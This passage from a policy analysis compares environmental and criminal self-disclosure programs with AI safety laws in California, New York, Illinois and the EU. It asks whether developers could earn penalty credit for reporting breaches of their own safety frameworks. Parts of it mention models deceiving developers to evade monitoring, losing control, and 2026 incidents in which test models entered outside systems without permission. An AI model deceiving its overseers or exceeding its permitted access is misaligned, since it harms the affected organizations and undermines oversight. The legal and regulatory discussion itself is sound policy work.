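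The threat of enforcement also appears to matter in other regimes. In Zhou's study of European cartels, an investigation in one market led to more leniency applications in other markets where the same companies were colluding. Toffel and Short conclude from the earlier work on EPA that regulators have to spend substantial enforcement resources to get companies to police themselves. Self-disclosure can help regulators do more with their enforcement budgets, but it is unlikely to remove the need for them.

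EPA's "Compliance First" memorandum, which Pritzlaff issued in December 2025, may provide a test. Fiscal year 2025 had already ended, so the table above doesn't reflect it. If the memorandum makes penalties rarer, total disclosures could stay near 550 a year while companies stop reporting their more expensive violations. To detect that, EPA would need to publish the kinds of violations companies disclose as well as the number.

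## Whether companies that disclosed complied better afterwards

Regulators find many violations by inspecting, so a company's record after disclosing depends partly on how often inspectors visit. In 2001 they visited about 3% of roughly 631,000 regulated hazardous waste facilities in the US, according to Stafford. Almost 90% had no visit between 1997 and 2001, so inspection records can't show whether those facilities obeyed the law.

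If inspectors visit disclosers less often than other companies, counts of detected violations can make disclosers look more compliant than they are. Suppose that 1,000 factories have disclosed a violation and 1,000 have not, and that 30% of each group is now breaking the law. Inspectors trust the disclosers more, so they visit 200 of them and 400 of the others. If they choose the factories at random, they will find about 60 violators among the disclosers and 120 among the rest. The disclosers appear to have half as many violators, although both groups break the law at the same rate.

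Dividing violations by inspections gives the correct violation rate here, 30% for both groups. But inspectors seldom choose companies at random. If they inspected companies that had disclosed only after a complaint, they might find violations in half of those inspections, and those companies would look less compliant than the others.

Comparisons between companies that disclosed and those that didn't are also subject to a selection effect, because the disclosers may have been more careful all along or may have recently hired a better manager. Counting later disclosures isn't a reliable way to measure compliance either, since the number of reports can change without any change in conduct.

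### Toxic releases after disclosure

Toffel and Short measured accidents instead of violations. This largely avoids the inspection problem, because facilities covered by the EPA's Toxics Release Inventory must report their toxic releases whether or not an inspector visits. The requirement covers facilities in certain industries that have at least ten employees and make or use enough of a listed chemical. They report one-time releases, such as those from a ruptured tank, separately from routine ones.

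Regular audits should prevent some of these accidents. A New Jersey regulator told the researchers that a storage tank needs a surrounding wall, or berm, large enough to hold everything in the tank if it bursts. An auditor who finds a crumbling berm can have it repaired before the tank leaks. The coatings factory's leak last spring would count as a one-time release if the chemical was on EPA's list and the factory used enough of it.

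But a one-time release is not always a violation, and a facility can break many rules without a release. A fall in releases would show that a facility had become safer in one respect, but not necessarily that it complied better.

To make a fair comparison, Toffel and Short matched each discloser with facilities that had not disclosed but were in the same industry and had exactly the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two years before the disclosure. The full sample contained 19,986 facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, including 688 disclosers. The researchers followed them from two years before the disclosure to as many as five years after it.

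They then compared each discloser's change over time with the change at its matched facilities. If a discloser's one-time releases fell from 1.7 a year to 1.2, while those at its matched facilities fell from 1.7 to 1.55, the estimated effect of disclosing would be 0.5 minus 0.15, or 0.35 fewer releases a year. Because the method compares each facility with its own past, a discloser that was always unusually careful does not distort the result.

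Facilities that disclosed had an estimated 0.35 fewer releases a year, a 20% fall from their average of 1.7 before the match year. Their odds of having any one-time release in a given year fell by 43%. These results come from facilities that reported to the Toxics Release Inventory, 5,582 of which were included in the main calculation.

Toffel and Short also split the facilities by their past record. A facility had a clean record if regulators had cited no violations and taken no enforcement action in the disclosure year or the two years before. Each row below compares disclosers with similar facilities that did not disclose, and the ranges are 95% intervals that follow from the published standard errors:

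| Disclosers | Change in one-time releases | Change in inspections |
|---|---|---|
| All | −20% (−27% to −12%) | −17% (−24% to −9%) |
| Clean record | −23% (−33% to −12%) | −23% (−31% to −12%) |
| Poor record | −7% (−20% to +8%) | −4% (−17% to +10%) |

The main threat to the result is that companies may have made other changes around the time they disclosed. A new plant manager might order an audit, report what it finds and replace the old tanks. Releases would then fall after the disclosure, but they would have fallen without it. Matching on past inspections and violations can't rule this out, because those records would not yet reflect the manager's arrival.

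An unusually bad year before disclosure could also make facilities appear to improve afterwards. If an unusual number of spills led a facility to audit itself and then disclose, its releases would probably have dropped back to normal anyway. The researchers did not match facilities on their earlier releases, but they found no significant difference between the trends of disclosers and non-disclosers in the two years before disclosure. That makes a bad year a less likely explanation, though two years is a short period for judging a trend in rare events.

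Facilities also report their own releases. A company that starts auditing may notice small spills it used to miss, and the legal definition of a one-time release includes chemicals released during a cleanup. Both would raise the reported count after disclosure, so the true improvement could be larger than 20%. Underreporting by disclosers would make the improvement look larger than it was, and the study has no independent measurements to check for it.

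### Clean records and poor ones

Toffel and Short found clear improvement only among disclosers with clean records. They suggest that a facility's existing skills, such as maintaining equipment and training staff, limit what it can gain from policing itself. A plant that has repeatedly broken the law may lack the staff or money to act on what an audit finds. Some facilities with poor records may also have claimed to police themselves without doing it. The researchers had no data to separate a lack of ability from a lack of effort and left that question to later work.

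Another possible explanation is the choice of comparison group. Disclosers with poor records were compared with other facilities with poor records, and regulators may already have been pressing both to improve. If enforcement was making all of these facilities safer, disclosure would have made less difference.

The evidence that the two groups differed is also weaker than it looks in the table. If disclosure had the same effect on both, a gap in releases at least this large would still appear about 6% of the time. The interval for poor performers includes a 20% fall, which is the estimate for disclosers as a whole. So although the study found no good evidence that disclosure helps companies with bad records, it doesn't show that disclosure has no effect on them.

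Despite these limits, the overall result is better than most research on voluntary programs would suggest. Toffel and Short reviewed that research and found that some programs with outside monitoring and certification had improved compliance or performance, but that most studies found little connection between joining a program and doing better. One study linked membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own program, to worse performance.

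Toffel and Short think the Audit Policy may differ from other voluntary programs because taking part is risky. A company can join many voluntary programs by filling in a form, but to use the Audit Policy it has to tell its regulator that it broke the law. A company with worse problems to hide may be unwilling to do that, so disclosure can help a regulator tell which companies are serious about complying.

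A facility that discloses violations and has a clean record afterwards is likely to have fewer accidents than a similar one that doesn't disclose, whether because disclosing made it safer or because safer companies choose to disclose. Regulators can use this pattern to decide where to send inspectors without knowing which explanation is right, but they need to know before deciding whether to offer larger discounts. If disclosure only identifies companies that were already about to improve, persuading more companies to disclose would not prevent any spills. It would also make disclosure less informative, because companies with no plans to improve would disclose to get the discount.

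### How inspectors treated disclosers

EPA does not promise fewer inspections to companies that use the Audit Policy, and its staff disagreed about what a disclosure means. One inspector told Toffel and Short that she would be less suspicious of a facility that disclosed. Another said he would be more suspicious, because a facility that makes one mistake is probably making others. A former EPA attorney said the agency tended to treat disclosures as a "red flag."

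The researchers found that Clean Air Act inspections fell by 17% at facilities that disclosed, compared with their matched facilities. Facilities in the sample averaged 0.64 inspections a year, so a 17% cut would spare a typical one about one inspection every nine years. As with releases, the fall was clear only at facilities with clean records. For inspections, the difference between facilities with and without clean records was unlikely to be due to chance.

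Regulators thus seem to have relaxed their scrutiny at the facilities where accidents declined and maintained it elsewhere. Toffel and Short credit them with reading disclosures accurately. But inspectors may have learned little from the disclosures. They could have relied on a facility's past record and been right because it predicted which disclosers would improve.

Stafford's results for hazardous waste are harder to reconcile with good targeting. She tested whether disclosing a violation in 2001 changed a facility's chance of being inspected in 2002. EPA's list of facilities that had disclosed a violation of any environmental law in 2001 had 1,158 entries, and 325 of them were among the 631,000 facilities regulated for hazardous waste. Disclosure reduced the chance of an inspection, but less for facilities with good records, the opposite of what Toffel and Short found.

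Part of the disagreement may come from what counts as a good record. Stafford counted any facility with no detected violations from 1997 to 2001 as having a good record, including those never inspected in that period. Her averages imply that about 94% of the facilities with good records had not been inspected in those years. Their chance of an inspection was already so low that disclosure could hardly reduce it further. Inspectors visited Clean Air Act facilities far more often, so a clean record there is better evidence of compliance, and regulators had more room to reward disclosure with fewer inspections.

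If the finding holds for hazardous waste, it is worrying, because the facilities with the most to gain from disclosing a minor violation as a distraction would be the ones inspectors had the best reason to visit.

Stafford's estimate also depends on an assumption about state laws that grant immunity for disclosed violations. Facilities that expect an inspection are more likely to disclose, so a simple comparison would mix the cause of a disclosure with its effect. Stafford used the immunity laws to separate the two, because they reduce the penalties a facility risks by disclosing. She assumed that the laws themselves give inspectors no reason to visit a facility more or less often.

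Immunity laws had no significant link to inspections in Stafford's data for 2002, which supports the assumption. But her earlier paper, *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* (2005), found that large hazardous waste facilities were more likely to be inspected in states with immunity laws. If states with these laws also inspected differently in 2002, her later estimate would partly reflect differences in state enforcement. Only about one in 1,900 facilities disclosed, which is another reason for caution.

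### Compliance among all regulated facilities

A disclosure program could also change the behavior of companies that never use it. Some might audit themselves and fix what they find without reporting it, while others might take less care. Studying only the companies that disclosed would miss both effects.

Stafford's 2005 study covers about 9,500 facilities that managed hazardous waste or produced large quantities of it. The data run from 1992 to 2001, which includes years before and after EPA introduced the Audit Policy. Stafford could not tell which facilities had audited or disclosed, because companies don't have to inform EPA of their audits and the agency's public file of disclosure cases was incomplete. EPA's Midwest office listed 31 disclosure cases on its website, but only 7 of them were in the file.

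She therefore asked whether violations became less common once federal or state policies took effect. She counted only violations that inspectors found, and left out those that companies disclosed. For a typical facility in New York, her model gives these probabilities for a single year, with each row adding one policy to those above it:

| Policies in force | Chance of an inspection | Chance of a violation |
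|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 21% |
| The federal Audit Policy | 31% | 18% |
| State audit privilege as well | 28% | 15% |
| State immunity as well | 32% | 16% |
| A state self-disclosure policy as well | 22% | 12% |

The three-point fall after the Audit Policy is the least certain figure in the table, because most of the terms measuring the policy's effect on violations were not statistically significant. Violations clearly fell at facilities with operating permits, at those that inspectors had visited the year before, and in the EPA region that includes California. They rose at facilities that took in waste from elsewhere and in the region covering the northern Rocky Mountains and the Dakotas.

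Because EPA introduced the policy everywhere at once, the model's estimate of the policy's effect could also include progress that had other causes, such as companies' growing experience with rules that had changed shortly before 1992.

The state results come from a better comparison, because only some states adopted these policies, and they did so at different times. Privilege laws and self-disclosure policies were each associated with fewer violations. Stafford suggests that privilege encourages companies to audit and correct problems before they become violations. Yet the 1998 study by the National Conference of State Legislatures reportedly found that privilege and immunity laws had no effect on auditing. States that adopted the policies may also have changed their enforcement or their help for companies at the same time.

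State self-disclosure policies were associated with a ten-point drop in the chance of an inspection, and fewer inspections reveal fewer violations. Stafford's model corrects for this by estimating how uninspected facilities would have fared. The correction requires a variable that affects inspections but not a facility's own conduct. Stafford used the number of violations found in the state the previous year, reasoning that companies generally don't know it. But a high number may also reflect lasting causes of poor compliance in the state, such as outdated equipment, which would make the correction unreliable.

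Even if the fall in violations was real, facilities that disclosed could account for only a little of it. If a fifth of the 9,500 facilities disclosed at some point, which is probably far too many, and each then broke the rules 20% less often, the share of facilities in violation would fall from 21% to about 20.2%. The rest of a fall to 18% would have to come from companies that audited without disclosing, changes in enforcement or something unrelated to the policy.

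Stafford therefore measured something different from Toffel and Short, so neither result confirms the other. A program could make disclosers safer while weakening deterrence for everyone else, or could improve conduct generally without changing the companies that report. Neither study found a general decline in compliance. This should somewhat reassure critics who feared that waiving penalties would lead companies to take less care, especially since Stafford's sample included companies that might have been tempted to do so. It is weaker support for the claim that disclosure itself improves compliance.

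### Repeat offending after declinations and settlements

These studies concern pollution and hazardous waste, and their results may not apply to corporate crime. After disclosing a leak, a company can inspect its tanks more often, but preventing another bribe means stopping employees from doing something they will try to hide.

One measure of later compliance in corporate criminal enforcement is whether a company faces another criminal case after a declination or settlement. This measure depends on detection even more than measures of environmental compliance do, because companies must report their toxic releases every year but file no such reports on bribes. A company with no second case may have reformed, or it may have become better at concealing misconduct.

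Repeat cases also take years to appear. Balt's alleged bribes continued for about six years and Bosch's unlicensed exports for four. If either company broke the law again soon after its 2026 declination, prosecutors might not learn of it until the 2030s. The first cases under the department-wide policy therefore can't yet show whether its declinations lead to better conduct.

Counting repeat offenders among companies that settle can also be misleading. Suppose that 10 of this year's 74 corporate cases, or 14%, involve companies with an earlier case. The rate at which companies reoffend depends instead on how many settled in earlier years. Those 10 would be 10% of 100 earlier companies but only 1% of 1,000. Large companies will also reappear more often because they have more employees who could commit a crime.

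A count of repeat offenders doesn't isolate the effect of self-disclosure either, because it mixes companies that came forward with companies that were caught. Separating the two groups would help, but disclosure also affects who gets counted. A company that reports a second offense is counted as a repeat offender and one that hides it isn't, so a program that taught companies to keep reporting would look like a failure. But under the Justice Department's rules, a criminal settlement in the past five years counts against a company that wants another declination, so some companies may not report a second offense.

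A fairer test would compare companies that disclosed with companies of similar size that prosecutors caught committing the same kind of crime, and follow both for at least as long as such crimes usually stay hidden. It would need evidence that doesn't depend on the companies' own reports, such as cases brought by foreign authorities. Even then, the government would not watch the two groups equally closely afterwards, because a company that was caught may have to accept a monitor, while a company with a declination has none. If the companies that were caught behaved better, the monitors might be the reason, so the comparison would be weak evidence about the effect of disclosing.

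## What AI safety laws require developers to report

Developers of the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will test their models for severe risks and what they will do if a model reaches certain risk levels. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that, before each new model is released, outside experts will test whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. A team in a hurry releases a model before the experts have finished that test. The experts finish a month later and find nothing dangerous, and nobody has misused the model in the meantime.

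Whether the company has broken the law depends on its size and which laws apply to it. This matters for self-disclosure because an authority can only reduce a penalty that it could otherwise impose.

### Promises and legal duties

A framework that a company adopts purely by choice carries no penalty of its own. Neither does the accord on "super intelligence" that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on September 29, 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company that dropped its auditor would owe nothing under the accord and would have no penalty to reduce by confessing. (If the company told customers or investors that it still had one, it could face a case for deception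 under other laws.)

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including risk thresholds, cybersecurity and the use of outside evaluators, but each developer chooses its own thresholds and tests. Releasing a model before finishing a test is therefore illegal if the developer's framework promised to finish the test first, but may be legal for a competitor whose framework made no such promise.

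Holding developers to their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. A company that runs nineteen of twenty promised tests has broken the law, but it would have complied by promising ten and running those. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes any material change within 30 days and gives a justification.

### Four laws compared

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois law, SB 315, closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU's AI Act instead relies on a code of practice that developers can choose to sign.

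| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Who needs a framework | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if their revenue exceeded $500 million the year before | Same as California | Same as California | Developers of the most capable models that sign the code |
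| Must the developer follow it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signatories commit to it; the Act itself requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Incidents to report | Mainly those that cause death, injury or catastrophic damage | Same as California | Similar to California | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights |
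| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
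| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

"Operations" are the arithmetic steps a computer performs in training the model. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The EU sets no minimum revenue for developers.

The AI Act does not make breaking a framework an offense in itself. If a signatory of the code skipped the biological weapons test, the Commission would have to show that the company had failed to assess or reduce a systemic risk, and the broken commitment would be evidence. In California and New York, the attorney general only has to show that the developer did not do what it promised in its framework.

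The maximum penalties differ much more than the duties do. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, while the EU's is $600 million. Amendments reduced the maximum in California's SB 53 from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York cut both of its maximums by 90%, leaving $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

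Neither state's statute explains how to count violations. If a developer releases one model without running ten promised tests, a court could find one violation or ten, so the maximum penalty in California would be either $1 million or $10 million.

The penalties also leave out smaller developers. In California and New York, any company that trains a model above the computing threshold must report critical safety incidents, but the penalty for failing to report applies only to those with more than $500 million in revenue. A start-up earning $100 million that hid an incident would break the law but owe no civil penalty under these statutes.

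### Which incidents developers must report

California requires a report of a "critical safety incident," which can take four forms:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
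- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

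Only the fourth kind of incident can be reportable before anyone is harmed. According to the Assembly's analysis, amendments narrowed some of the categories to incidents that result in harm. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft to California, but a signatory to the EU's code would have to report it within five days.

SB 53's narrow definition did not cover the OpenAI hack of summer 2026, and State Senator Scott Wiener, the law's author, considered the narrower law a mistake (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend by November 16 how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents." He also asked for ways to require independent verification of frameworks (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders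 California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The order did not change what developers must report.

The deadlines differ in length and in when they start. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72-hour period starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. California's 15-day period starts when the developer "discovers" the incident, but Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead* points out that the law doesn't define that term.

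Suppose an engineer finds records on June 1 suggesting that a model escaped control and injured someone, and the company's investigation confirms it on June 20. If the records were enough to support a reasonable belief that this happened, New York's deadline is June 4. California's is June 16 if the engineer's finding counts as discovery, but July 5 if only the confirmation does. A developer that relies on the later date risks a court ruling that the engineer's finding was the discovery. Both states let developers amend their reports, so a company can file early and correct the report later.

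### A breach without an incident

The unfinished biological weapons test is not a critical safety incident under any of the four definitions. A developer can break its framework without having an incident to report, and can have an incident without breaking its framework:

| Event | Framework broken? | Incident report due in California? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer skips a promised test and nobody is hurt | Yes | No |
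| The developer skips a promised security check, thieves copy the model's weights and nobody is hurt | Yes | No |
| The developer keeps every promise, but loses control of a model that then injures someone | No | Yes |
| In ordinary use, a model deceives the developer to avoid monitoring and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Not necessarily | Yes |

Reports in the last two rows are mandatory, so they are not strictly self-disclosure. In the first two rows, the developer has broken the law but neither California nor New York requires it to report the violation, so self-disclosure is possible. New York could require these reports without a new statute, because the office that administers the RAISE Act, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, may consider additional reporting requirements if they would make AI safer or more transparent.

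The authorities may still learn of a breach in other ways. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the other steps it took to follow its framework. If a summary leaves out the biological weapons test, that might prompt questions, and falsely claiming that the test was complete would be a second violation. Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, though a developer that never carried out an assessment would have nothing to summarize.

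The state is probably more likely to learn of a violation from employees. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing critical incident risk who tell the attorney general about a violation of the act, if they have reasonable cause to believe it occurred. A company's failure to follow its own framework counts as a violation. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports and share them with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The directors could learn about the unfinished test in a quarterly meeting and, though they would have no duty to tell the state, have good reason to fear that an employee will.

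Illinois goes furthest by requiring large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The audit report must explain each deviation and goes to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that California and New York have no similar requirement. An audit would make the state more likely to learn of a skipped test, provided the developer kept records that reveal it.

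### What the laws offer developers that come forward

Neither California's nor New York's law guarantees a lower penalty to a developer that reports its own violation. Both laws base the penalty on the severity of the violation and don't mention self-reporting or cooperation. Neither has a cure period, a set time in which a company can fix a violation and avoid a penalty. LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, which reproduces the official summary of the Illinois bill, lists no penalty reduction for self-reporting or cooperation either, although a summary could omit a minor provision. An attorney general can choose not to sue a company that reports itself, but a company can't count on that when deciding whether to report.

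All three states have a good-faith exception, but it covers only statements. A developer is not liable for a false claim about its risks or its compliance if it made the claim in good faith and the claim was reasonable under the circumstances. If managers wrote in March that the company had followed its framework, then learned in May that a required test was unfinished, the exception could protect the March statement but would not excuse releasing the model early. The managers don't have to correct the statement to keep the protection, but they lose it if they repeat the claim in June. A company therefore takes on a risk by checking its own compliance, as companies do when they audit their own pollution.

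The states also keep certain reports confidential. California exempts three kinds from its public records law: critical incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use, and reports by protected employees. A voluntary letter admitting to a skipped test is not among them, although another exemption, such as one for investigative files, might cover it. Confidentiality would therefore be less certain for a voluntary report than for a required one. New York's exemption has the same gap. Illinois's act exempts specified information from public disclosure.

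Reports kept from the public can still lead to enforcement. California can pass incident reports to other state agencies and the federal government, and New York's office must consider sending them to the attorney general. Neither statute stops the state from using a developer's report against that developer. New York and Illinois limit developers' exposure to lawsuits by giving private parties no right to sue under their acts, but lawsuits under other laws remain possible.

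The EU gives some credit, mostly for making and keeping commitments. Article 101 of the AI Act requires the Commission to consider a developer's commitments under the code of practice when it sets a fine. Article 93 comes closer to a cure period. If a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk during talks with the Commission, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. A developer could get this result after being caught, so Article 93 does not reward reporting first.

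Article 99 of the EU AI Act tells national authorities to consider, when setting fines, whether a company reported the violation itself and how far it cooperated. These fines apply, for example, to companies that sell high-risk AI systems such as hiring software. Article 101, which covers fines for developers of general-purpose models, has no equivalent provision. The Commission may still be able to consider a developer's self-report under the general principle that fines should be proportionate, but the developer has no written assurance that it will.

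### Enforcement so far

By December 2026, neither California's attorney general nor the European Commission appears to have announced a penalty against a developer under these laws, and the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. In November, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) were still advising California on how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incoming information about incidents. *Trust but Verify*, their report on implementing SB 53, also argued that the state needs to make sure developers report enough about serious incidents.

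The lack of announced penalties is weak evidence that developers are following their frameworks, because incident reports are confidential and the state may have undisclosed investigations. Starting January 1, 2027, California must produce an annual anonymized summary of the incidents it has reviewed and a separate summary of employees' reports. The incident summary will not include framework breaches that caused no incident unless California starts collecting reports of them.

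## Applying disclosure credit to AI developers' safety frameworks

Suppose a developer's framework says that employees may not use a new model as a coding assistant until a team has finished testing whether it can break into computer systems. On March 2, engineers give 400 colleagues access while the test is still running. On April 20, a compliance officer notices the problem when comparing the access and test records during a quarterly review. Nobody seems to have been hurt, but the early access still breaks California law. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that SB 53 requires large developers' frameworks to cover internal use of their models. The law also requires developers to follow their frameworks.

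No authority appears to have applied the EPA or Justice Department conditions to a case like this one, so any account of how they would work is an inference from their wording and past decisions.

### The early deployment under existing conditions

The systematic discovery condition transfers easily. A scheduled comparison of access and test records is the kind of documented, periodic check that EPA rewards with a full waiver. A developer could also hire outsiders to do this check. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) explores such reviews because it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks.

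**Voluntary discovery.** EPA gives no credit for violations found through monitoring that the law already requires. In California, a developer that promises quarterly compliance reviews in its framework has arguably made them a legal duty. Under EPA's rule, it would get no credit for a breach found in one of those reviews, while a competitor that promised no reviews could get a full waiver for the same breach. Illinois's compulsory audits would cause a similar problem from 2028. A state that copied EPA's rule would need an exception for promised reviews.

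The Justice Department asks only whether the company already had a duty to report the misconduct to the department. A state version of that rule would suit the early deployment better, since neither California nor New York requires developers to report a breach that causes no incident.

**Promptness.** EPA's 21-day disclosure period begins when any employee has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The engineers who opened access on March 2 probably knew that the test was still running. If they also knew what the framework required, the deadline passed on March 23, four weeks before the compliance officer looked. In many framework breaches, an employee will know from the start, because somebody has to decide to go ahead without the test. The Justice Department's standard of a "reasonably prompt" report is less predictable but more forgiving, and a late report made in good faith can still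 earn near-miss credit.

**Independent discovery.** The main risk for the developer is that its own staff will report first. If one of the 400 colleagues wrote to the attorney general before the company disclosed, EPA's rule would end the company's eligibility. Under the Justice Department's exception for internal reports, if a colleague used the company's anonymous channel on March 10 and told the authorities on March 12, the developer would have until July 8 at the latest to disclose.

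**Correction.** The developer can withdraw access in an afternoon and finish the test in a few weeks, well within EPA's 60-day limit. But by April 20 the model has been in use inside the company for seven weeks. If the test shows that it can break into systems, someone has to check whether it did, and whether the code it wrote is safe to keep.

That search could be quick or very expensive. In July 2026, Anthropic took two days to find three incidents among 141,006 test runs. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data for misaligned behavior, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Sixty days at that rate would cost more than $30 million. Searching seven weeks of one model's records should cost far less, but a state would have to specify whether correcting the breach includes the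 search.

EPA refuses credit for a violation if a similar one occurred at the same facility within the past three years. An AI developer may launch several models a year, each with its own tests. If the whole company counts as one facility, a developer that deploys a model before finishing its tests can't earn credit for reporting that it did the same with another model the next year. If each model counts as a separate facility, the developer could earn credit at every launch. One compromise would be to refuse credit only when the fix promised after the first violation should have prevented the new one, for example if the developer had agreed to install a software lock on untested models and never did.

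**Serious harm.** EPA excludes violations that may have presented an imminent and substantial danger. On April 20 nobody knows whether this violation did, because the developer hasn't finished the test that would show it. A bad result might disqualify the developer, so it has a reason to make the late test easy. The Justice Department's approach weakens that incentive because prosecutors weigh the harm against the company's cooperation. A state could also judge eligibility by what the developer knew when it reported.

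The Justice Department's policy would be of little use to this developer because it covers crimes, while SB 53 provides for civil penalties. A declination would matter only if the same conduct also broke a criminal law, for instance if executives had knowingly lied to investors about the test.

### When model weights leak

The conditions for disclosure credit work much worse if a developer skips a promised security check and thieves copy the model's weights. The developer can fix the security flaw but can't recall the copies, whereas a factory can dig up soil it has contaminated.

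The developer therefore could not meet EPA's correction condition, read literally, and the harm exclusion would probably apply as well. The developer would have no assurance of credit for a report that authorities would want within hours, while they could still warn likely targets. EPA's policy has the same weakness when a chemical leak is heading toward a drinking-water well.

The Justice Department defines remediation as finding and fixing the causes of misconduct, which a developer can do even when the damage is permanent. A state could use that definition and offer partial credit. The EU takes a simpler approach to such cases by requiring signatories of its code to report a theft of weights within days, whether or not they get anything in return. But even a legal duty doesn't help much if the authority is unlikely to learn that a developer ignored it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage,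 Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone carrying weights out of a data center on a USB stick, which auditors would struggle to detect.

### What a waiver is worth

Consider again a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue. If reporting had no other costs, a full waiver would save the developer the maximum fine multiplied by its chance of being caught:

| Detection probability | California, or a first violation in New York ($1 million) | A later violation in New York ($3 million) | EU ($600 million) |
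|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $30,000 | $6 million |
| 5% | $50,000 | $150,000 | $30 million |
| 20% | $200,000 | $600,000 | $120 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $300 million |

Suppose that lawyers, record searches and delays would cost $2 million whether the developer reported the breach or was caught. With a full waiver, reporting in California costs less than staying silent only if the chance of being caught is above 67%. The threshold is 40% for a later violation in New York and about 0.3% in the EU.

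California could not fix this with a larger discount, because it would already be waiving the whole fine. The $1 million fine is itself too small. This developer takes in that much about every 26 minutes, and OpenAI's search through its records costs that much in less than two days. If waiting for the test would have delayed work worth more than $1 million, the developer would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain to be caught.

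A court could treat ten skipped tests as ten violations, which would lower California's threshold for reporting from 67% to 17%.

Reputation could matter more than the fine. Suppose that exposure by a journalist would cost the developer $20 million, mostly in lost customers, while self-reporting would still cost $2 million. Reporting one violation in California would then be worthwhile if the chance of being caught exceeded 14% with no waiver, or 10% with a full waiver. This assumes that customers would forgive a company that came forward, which nobody has measured for AI developers.

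The EU figures are maximums, and the Commission might impose a far smaller fine for a late test that found nothing. A fine of $6 million, 1% of the maximum, would raise the threshold from 0.3% to 25%.

If the Commission did impose fines near the maximum, a full waiver would be too generous. With a 20% chance of being caught, a developer that stayed silent would expect to pay about $120 million. A waiver would reduce the cost of a breach to $2 million, so a developer that stood to gain $10 million from early deployment could commit the breach, confess and still profit. By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, the developer should still pay a fine of about $118 million after disclosing, a discount of roughly 80%.

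A developer that operates in both places also has to consider whether a report to California would reach the Commission. Suppose the Commission would impose a $6 million fine if it learned about the breach, and the report raises the chance of that from 5% to 50%. That adds $2.7 million to the expected cost of reporting, more than California's entire fine. A state waiver would be worth little without some agreement between the two authorities.

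### Three disclosures from 2026

In 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each acknowledged that models under test had entered outside organizations' computer systems without permission. No authority decided any of these cases under a self-disclosure program, and they involved intrusions, not missed tests. But their dates can be compared with the programs' timing rules:

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI (Australia) |
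|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest intrusion | April | May | June 19 |
| Company learned of it | July 24 | July | By August 12 |
| Company notified the affected organizations | July 27 | No date published | September 10 |
| Time from learning to notice | 3 days | Unknown | At least 29 days |
| Public account | July 30 | September 18, after a newspaper asked | Later in September, from the Australian government |

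*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic notified its testing partner and the affected organizations, but mentions no report to an authority. Anthropic would have easily met EPA's 21-day deadline if it had sent the same notice to a regulator. It began investigating on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar intrusion. The two organizations it managed to reach had not noticed anything, so the discovery also seems to have been independent.

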